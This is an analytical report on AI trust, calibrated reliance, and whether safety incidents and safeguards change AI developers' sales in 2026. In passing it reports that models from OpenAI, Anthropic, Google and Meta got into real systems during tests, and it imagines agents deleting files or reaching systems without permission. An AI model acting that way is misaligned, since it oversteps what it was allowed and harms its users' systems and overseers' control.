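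AI use has risen while trust has fallen or stayed flat. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, while the share of employees using it at work rose from 54% to 67%. In the United States, Pew found that chatbot use rose from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although it changed the question's wording slightly. The share with little or no confidence in AI companies was 59% in both years.

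These trends are compatible with the correlation between trust and use. Imagine that Ana, Ben and Carl rate their trust in AI at 6, 5 and 3 out of 7, and use it on three days, one day and no days a week. Two years later, each trusts it one point less and uses it two days more. Ana still trusts and uses it most, so trust and use are still correlated, even though use rose as trust fell. A company that looked only at the correlation might spend money on its reputation when usefulness or low prices were driving its growth.

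The split between using AI and trusting it is clearest among young Americans. In Pew's survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 or over. But 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those 50 or over. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 who trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026. Among all adults, it fell from 31% to 27%.

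Trust in a brand can also differ from trust in AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that the share of people in Japan willing to rely on AI systems fell from 43% in 2022 to 21% in 2024. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), which tracks brands, later found that ChatGPT and Gemini had each gained 15.5 percentage points in their share of Japanese users in a year, and that trust in them had also risen. Attitudes may have changed between the two surveys, or people may feel differently about a product on their phone than about "AI systems".

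In Zou's survey, 59% of people who ranked both assistants trusted Anthropic's Claude more than ChatGPT. But Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT. Fewer people had heard of Claude, and habit and price probably also affected which assistant people used.

Zou, who works for the company Profound, argues that people come to trust Claude by using it. Of Claude's users, 76% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. But people who already trusted Claude were more likely to try it, and those it disappointed may have stopped using it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give Claude to a random group of people who had never used it.

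### What people say would change their minds

Gillespie and colleagues also asked whether eight measures would make people more willing to trust an AI system. They found that 84% would trust it more if someone monitored its accuracy, and the same share if a person could override it. A check by an independent third party ranked last, but 74% still said it would increase their trust.

These answers probably overstate the effect on behaviour, because people don't have to give anything up to agree to an extra safeguard in a survey. A customer who wants an outside audit may not want to pay $3 a month for it or wait six weeks longer for a new model.

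The study's statistical model suggests that perceived benefits matter more for trust than perceived risks. A standard-sized increase in expected benefits went with a 0.23 increase in trust on the same scale, while a similar increase in worry about risks went with a 0.08 decrease. The largest figure, 0.62, was for a combination of faith in existing laws and confidence in the institutions that develop and use AI. That combination is close to trust itself, so the figure may be high partly because people answer similar questions in similar ways.

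Richard Edelman's public relations firm polled about 5,000 people in Brazil, China, Germany, the UK and the United States in October 2025. Edelman (2025) blamed public unease about AI on fears about jobs and a poor understanding of what it offers the average consumer. If he is right, a useful new feature may increase trust more than a better safety policy would, even if the policy does more to make AI safe.

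### When the model makes mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people watch a statistical model make forecasts, then asked them whether they would bet on the model or on a human. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when it had beaten the human. The finding made many companies worry that one visible error would drive users away.

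The larger problem with language models seems to be that people don't notice the errors. Dietvorst's participants learned the right answer after each forecast, but someone who asks a chatbot about tax law may never find out that its answer was wrong.

Even experts can miss mistakes in AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors trained in using AI to diagnose six cases with a model's advice. Half received sound advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The doctors who received sound advice scored about 85%, and the others scored about 73%. The doctors could have ignored the bad advice, but often they did not. The study is small, so the true effect could be quite different.

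Explanations do not reliably help people judge when to rely on an AI's answers. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that adding explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A company that measured only average trust would have seen an improvement from the explanations and missed the increased reliance on wrong answers.

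Admitting uncertainty can make an AI more useful by lowering people's trust in it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and answered more accurately, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers.

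### Labels, audits and human review

A label can show customers that somebody has checked a system, so they don't have to read an audit. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of labels on 302 people who considered hypothetical uses of AI, some with higher stakes than others. A label raised both their trust and their stated willingness to use the system. However, the participants did not have to pay for a product or live with its results, and real customers might not notice the label.

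The label's effect is also no evidence of the audit's quality. If customers can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, companies have a reason to buy the cheaper one.

People also want a human to check AI's work, especially in medicine. Patients and other consumers quoted in *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), an Australian survey, asked for a clinician to review AI summaries before patients saw them. An older experiment suggests that human involvement also affects real choices. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge offered university students a free stress assessment. 40% signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis, compared with 26% when a computer would. Later in the research, resistance to AI disappeared when it only advised a doctor who made the final decision.

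Newer evidence is less encouraging. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 2,280 people identical medical advice in two experiments. They told some that it came from a doctor, some from AI, and some from a doctor using AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when told AI was involved, even alongside a doctor. So although adding a human may reassure people about a system they expect to be automated, they think less of a doctor who uses AI.

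Whether human review makes a system safer is a separate question. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) cites the argument that many rules requiring human oversight rely on untested assumptions about what reviewers can do. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, although they often did better than people without AI. A company can truthfully advertise that a human reviews every answer even if the reviewer rejects good answers and approves bad ones.

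### Does protection against catastrophe affect choice?

Hardly any experiments seem to have tested whether measures against catastrophic risk change which AI product people choose. Researchers have tested features that affect users more directly, such as price, privacy and performance.

In Zou's survey, each person made six choices between hypothetical plans with different prices and data rules. Users would pay the most, about $11.20 a month, to stop humans from reading their conversations. In *Demand for Conversational AI*, Ash, Capozza and Galletta ran a similar experiment with 1,989 Americans and found that privacy and personalisation affected demand, but the way people interacted with the chatbot did not. Neither experiment appears to have offered a plan with better protection against weapons or loss of control.

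Lee and Yang (2025) registered a larger experiment, *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, in which about 5,000 American adults would each make ten choices between AI assistants. The options vary in provider type, performance, access and price, so the results may show whether people prefer an assistant from a public body to one from a private company. That would help measure confidence in the provider, but not how much people value safety from catastrophic risk.

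Privacy results are a poor guide to how customers will respond to catastrophic risk, because a customer who pays for privacy gets the benefit herself. A subscriber who switches to a developer with better bioweapon safeguards faces almost the same risk of an epidemic as before, and so does a neighbour who stays with the cheaper product. She might still switch on principle, as some people pay more for fair trade coffee, but she has little selfish reason to.

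*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports another privacy experiment, which complicates the link with trust in companies. Consent and anonymisation made people less concerned about sharing chatbot data, but whether the data went to a hospital or a technology company made no significant difference. People may care more about a specific protection than about who provides it. If that also applies to catastrophic risk, a developer would gain more by explaining one safeguard clearly than by presenting itself as the responsible company.

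Polls show strong public support for safety rules. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that American voters preferred required safeguards to either a ban or no regulation. Gallup and the think tank SCSP found majority support for independent expert testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling in which Americans preferred independent evaluation to companies assessing themselves.

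These polls are good evidence that regulation is popular, but weak evidence that safety attracts customers. Voters can want a rule without being willing to pay extra for a company that follows it voluntarily, because a law would bind every developer and so protect them much more than changing their own subscription would.

A developer could learn more by randomly showing visitors one of two descriptions of the same subscription. One would mention that outside experts had tested the model's bioweapon safeguards, and the other would describe a new feature at similar length. The developer would compare how many people subscribed in each group instead of asking their opinions. If half of the visitors who saw the feature description subscribed, the developer would need about 4,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 53% with the safeguards description. Large developers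 get that many visitors in minutes, so cost cannot explain the lack of published results.

### Trust that matches reliability

Calibrated trust is trust that matches a system's reliability. It can matter more than the model's reliability alone. In the example below, a company replaces its model with a better one, and users start to check its output less.

| | Errors in 1,000 answers | Share of errors users catch | Errors that pass |
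|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | Half | 25 |
| Better model, same checking | 30 | Half | 15 |
| Better model, less checking | 30 | A tenth | 27 |

The better model makes 40% fewer errors, but users miss two more of them than before. To do better than before, they would have to catch at least six of the model's 30 errors. A customer survey would probably show higher trust and satisfaction after the change, and nobody would notice the additional missed errors until they caused trouble.

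In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to each assess 44 job applications with help from AI. Recruiters with the better AI made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one, apparently because they paid less attention. Two in three of the employees Gillespie and colleagues surveyed had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half had made mistakes at work because of AI.

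Products that are pleasant to use may make this worse. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people evaluated an AI system for reviewing scientific literature. They rated it highly for usability, and 22 would have accepted its summaries and reports without further checks. People who expected the system to save more time were more willing to skip checking, although the correlation was modest (0.30).

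Checking less is sometimes reasonable. If users of the old model checked 500 answers and users of the new one check 100, at two minutes each, the new model's users save over 13 hours. That is worth two extra errors in newsletter drafts, but not in drug doses.

Users catch more errors when they know where the model is weak. If 20 of the better model's 30 errors are in 100 answers about drug doses, checking those answers could catch all 20, while checking 100 answers at random would catch about three. The company can help by telling users which kinds of answer are wrong most often, even if this makes the product look worse.

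People can also lose out by trusting AI too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those with only ordinary resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors with GPT-4 probably dismissed good advice, although others may not have known how to ask for it.

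A company that treats higher trust as a goal in itself will be tempted to use confident wording, long explanations and certification from a lenient auditor, all of which can raise trust without making the product more reliable. It would learn more by recording how often users accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A hospital, for example, could put 20 known errors into a training exercise each month. If staff caught ten before a model upgrade and only two afterwards, the hospital should add checks before the staff's greater confidence in the model harms patients.

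## What safety failures and safety decisions have done to use and sales

At the signing of the White House accord in September, Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that AI works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Companies often also claim that customers will reward safe developers and leave careless ones. In 2026, several developers had public safety failures and one lost government business because it stood on principle, so there is now some evidence of how customers respond.

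### What a fair test needs

Revenue growth after a serious incident doesn't prove that the incident did no harm. Suppose a developer earns $6.7 billion in one quarter, discloses an incident, and earns $10 billion in the next. If it would have earned $10.7 billion without the incident, the incident cost it $700 million, even though its revenue rose by about half.

To estimate how much an incident hurt use or sales, a researcher needs the date customers learned of it, figures from before and after that date, and a similar company that had no incident. If the developer loses 4% of its subscribers that month and the similar company loses 3%, the incident probably explains about one percentage point of the loss. The researcher also has to allow for price cuts, new models and other news.

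OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July gives a clear date from which to measure any change in its use and sales, but there is no clean comparison with other large developers. Anthropic disclosed its own breaches nine days later, and Google and Meta have also acknowledged that their models got into real systems during tests, as Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) recounts. A customer who wanted to leave OpenAI over the incident had few large developers with a better record to choose from.

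### OpenAI and Anthropic after July

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The figure comes from an unnamed person, and OpenAI declined to comment. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI told investors ChatGPT's paying customers had risen slightly, to about 100 million.

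Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the same quarter, about 47% more than in the second quarter, when its revenue grew by 144%. The two companies' totals are not directly comparable. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.

OpenAI had the worse incident, yet it gained momentum while Anthropic slowed down. The Straits Times credits OpenAI's new models, price cuts and agents. For Anthropic's slowdown, thezvi suggests that users disliked several of its Opus models, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and that customers objected to a rule on keeping their data. These explanations don't rule out an effect from the incidents, and OpenAI disclosed nothing until nearly three weeks into the quarter.

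OpenAI's revenue figures also vary too much to reveal a modest loss of customers. In October it put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, roughly $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи* (2026).

Better evidence comes from Ramp, a payments company that can see which of its American business customers pay each developer. Ramp Economics Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) and *Cracks in the AI thesis* provide the June and July figures below. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* and Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) provide the later ones. The August figure is calculated from the change in September.

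| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying OpenAI | Businesses paying Anthropic | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% | The US government restricts new models from both companies |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% | Both companies disclose breaches |
| August | About 39.5% | About 43.5% | OpenAI publishes its findings on Hugging Face |
| September | 40.6% | 43.8% | OpenAI releases Astra and later pauses training |
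| October | 40.6% | 44.8% | OpenAI resumes training |

OpenAI's share fell by only about 0.2 points in August, when the loss should have shown up if many businesses had left over the scandal. It had fallen by 0.1 points in June, when there was no scandal. The comparison with Anthropic depends on the months chosen. From June to October, Anthropic gained 2.4 points and OpenAI 1.1, which might suggest that customers punished OpenAI, but from August to September, OpenAI gained more than four times as much as Anthropic.

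Prices changed much more than these shares did. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that the average price of a million tokens in Ramp's data fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by 9 September, and that both developers had announced a series of price cuts in the previous month. A business that was slightly worried about OpenAI may have stayed with it because its prices had fallen.

Businesses could have left. Ramp's economist has heard that customers have more bargaining power than developers in contract negotiations, and Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports that they switch easily based on performance, price and limits on the use of their data. But many pay several developers at once, so a firm could move nine-tenths of its work from ChatGPT to Claude, keep one OpenAI subscription and still count as a customer of both. Losing one very large customer would also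 barely change the share of businesses that pay each developer, even though 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's business revenue in Ramp's data.

SpaceX's AI business, which includes xAI, grew fastest in October. Its share of Ramp's businesses rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and Kharazian points to its coding tool and a popular agent. The numbers are small, but because xAI's limit on lying is loose, they are not evidence that buyers choose a developer by its risk framework.

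Less is known about consumers. Market Business News' *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (2026) summarises a working paper by Egan, Russel, Shi and Yao, who studied American card payments up to April 2026, before the incidents. They estimate that AI services keep 20% to 45% of paying customers for a year, and that switching increases around major model releases. At a constant rate, that means 6% to 13% leave every month. If a scandal drove away another 1%, the company might notice in its own records, but outsiders probably wouldn't.

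### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The strongest customer reaction in 2026 followed Anthropic's refusal to remove two limits on Claude that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. Hegseth also declared that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, according to *The Pentagon Blacklisted Anthropic. Then Claude Hit #1* (stephenvantran, 2026), a post on a personal blog.

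OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day, and Sam Altman said it included similar limits. Claude then rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, estimated that the number of Americans deleting ChatGPT's app rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before, to almost four times as many. That could still be a small share of users. If one in 2,000 normally deletes the app each day, about one in 500 did so that Saturday.

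Advertising may have been another reason for some of them. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT that month, which annoyed some users, and Anthropic mocked the change in Super Bowl commercials.

Businesses moved towards Anthropic too. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid Anthropic rose from 24.4% in February to 30.6% in March, according to Ramp Economics Lab's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026). But February's gain had already been a record, and nearly all of that month came before the dispute, so the dispute can explain only part of the rise in March.

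Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court in March that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic was asking the court to block those actions, so it had a reason to stress the damage. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns only of possible "material revenue losses", Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports. Government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. Total revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Any loss was small compared with that growth, although Anthropic might have grown faster without the government's actions.

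Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) argues that the disagreement was normal, since a company can refuse a buyer's terms and the buyer can go elsewhere. It was unusual, however, for the government to use a designation it had previously applied only to foreign companies. In the best-known procurement decision of the year, the government therefore punished a developer for keeping its safeguards.

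The episode is good evidence that a principled refusal can attract customers, but weaker evidence that safety measures in general do. The dispute was front-page news, and it concerned surveillance, which users could imagine happening to them. A developer that spends the same money on a better bioweapon filter will not get the same publicity or downloads.

### Safeguards that customers disliked

When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June, it said it would keep every prompt and answer for 30 days to look for misuse. A hacker can split an attack into small requests that look harmless one at a time, so a developer may need a record of them all. But a law firm or bank may have promised its clients that nobody else will hold their data.

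Business customers complained about Anthropic's data retention policy, and in August OpenAI offered to retain none of their data. Anthropic had named this kind of competition as a risk to its business, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. On 1 September, Anthropic announced a replacement policy that lets customers keep the records on their own servers while automated checks look for attacks. An Anthropic executive told CNBC that the company had spent hundreds of hours on the alternative with customers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

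Anthropic began introducing the new system in November. If it detects a problem, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic cannot see the data. This seems a good compromise when an outsider has broken into an honest customer's account. It is weaker when the customer is the attacker, because the attacker then holds the evidence. Customers and a competitor pushed Anthropic towards this version, which keeps the safeguard but probably protects third parties less well.

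The effect of restricting a whole model on its sales is harder to separate from the effect of its price. In June, US export restrictions led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, and the government approved Fable's return on 1 July. A month later, Fable accounted for 11.4% of what Ramp's customers spent on Anthropic's models, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 23% of what they spent on OpenAI's models.

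Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reports that the government had also held back GPT-5.6, approving early access one customer at a time. Restrictions alone therefore don't explain Fable's slow start. Fable cost about twice as much as Sol, and analysts and investors mainly blamed the price, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Priciest AI Model Struggles for Adoption as Cheaper Rivals Gain Ground*.

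OpenAI says its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but did not. Ramp's customers still spent 2.1% more on OpenAI's tokens that month than in September, compared with 0.5% more on Anthropic's. OpenAI had a cheaper new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to sell in October. Nobody outside the company can know what Astra would have earned, but customers clearly did not leave in large numbers because OpenAI withheld it.

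### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless taxis look like a better test of whether safety pays, because crashes are visible and passengers can choose another car. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

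California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. State officials said the company had not shown them the dragging, while Cruise said it had played them the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that a poor internet connection had disrupted the video in some meetings and that staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors gave up on the business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

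Alphabet's driverless taxi company, Waymo, publishes its crash data. A study of 56.7 million miles found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places, though most of the researchers worked for Waymo. Waymo's paid rides grew from about 10,000 a week in May 2023 to more than 250,000 a week in April 2025.

Cruise went down because the state took away its permits, so its fall doesn't show that passengers rewarded the safer company. Waymo's growth also reflects more cars, more cities and the loss of its main competitor. The comparison shows more clearly that a company can lose its permission to operate if officials stop believing what it tells them.

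That lesson applies to AI developers if they depend on a government permit that can be withdrawn. California had issued Cruise's permits, but frontier developers generally need no licence. The American government came close to requiring one when it held back Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and Hashim calls the result a de facto licensing regime.

AI developers would find Waymo's safety record harder to copy. Waymo's cars drive enough miles to produce hundreds of minor crashes, which researchers can compare with those of human drivers. No AI developer can publish a similar rate for engineered epidemics. Passengers also have reason to care about the record because their own safety depends on it. The woman whom Cruise's taxi dragged was not a customer, and she needed officials to act for her. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would also be non-customers who depend on officials.

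### When customers reward safety

Customers will pay to prevent a failure if they suffer from it themselves, can tell who caused it and can find a supplier with fewer such failures. An agent that deletes a customer's files once a month meets all three conditions. A developer that fixes the problem will keep more customers, whatever its motives.

Suppose one developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe and another has half that chance. There is a better than 99% chance that neither causes one over five years, so customers would see two identical records. Switching to the safer developer would also barely lower a customer's own risk.

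Some safeguards protect customers and can also reduce catastrophic risk. A control that keeps an agent out of systems it has no permission to use protects the customer's database now and might later contain a misaligned model, so customers have a reason to demand it. A filter on questions about pathogens doesn't benefit most customers and irritates the biologists it wrongly blocks, so market pressure will probably lead to filters that are too weak.

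Business customers may still care about catastrophic risk indirectly, because they can lose access to a dangerous model. Fable's users lost access overnight in June. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may have to withdraw models after launch if new abilities emerge, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). A hospital that fears losing its model has a reason to prefer a developer whose models regulators trust.

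### What a company can measure

A developer can learn far more from its own records than outsiders can from revenue figures.

| Measure | What to record | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Retention after an incident | Renewals and spending in the weeks before and after customers heard about it | A price cut or new model in the same weeks |
| Security reviews | Questions that customers ask before buying, how long the review takes and whether they buy | Customers may copy questions from a standard form |
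| Reasons for lost sales | The buyer's reason, collected by someone outside the sales team | Buyers may say "price" to avoid an argument |
| Trust by user group | How many people in each group let an agent read email, make payments or change files | An employer may have made the choice for them |

Suppose 1,000 business contracts come up for renewal in the month before an incident becomes public and another 1,000 in the month after. If 90% renew before and 87% after, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 4% of the time. The developer should check whether the renewal rate also dropped between the same months a year earlier, and whether this year's drop was largest among customers who had asked about the incident. Contract dates are useful here because customers usually set them long before the incident.

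Total spending by existing customers is a poor measure of how many have left. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% as of September. This means that for every $100 a group of customers had spent a year earlier, the same group was now spending about $900. If ten customers had each spent $10, four could have left in anger while the other six raised their spending to $150 each, and the figure would still be 900%.

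Customers who lose trust in an AI agent may restrict its permissions before they cancel. After reading about a break-in, an accountant might keep her subscription but stop letting the agent open her clients' files. If accountants do this and programmers don't, the company knows which customers to ask and what worries them. It should also check whether the worry is justified and, if so, fix the agent before trying to win back their trust.
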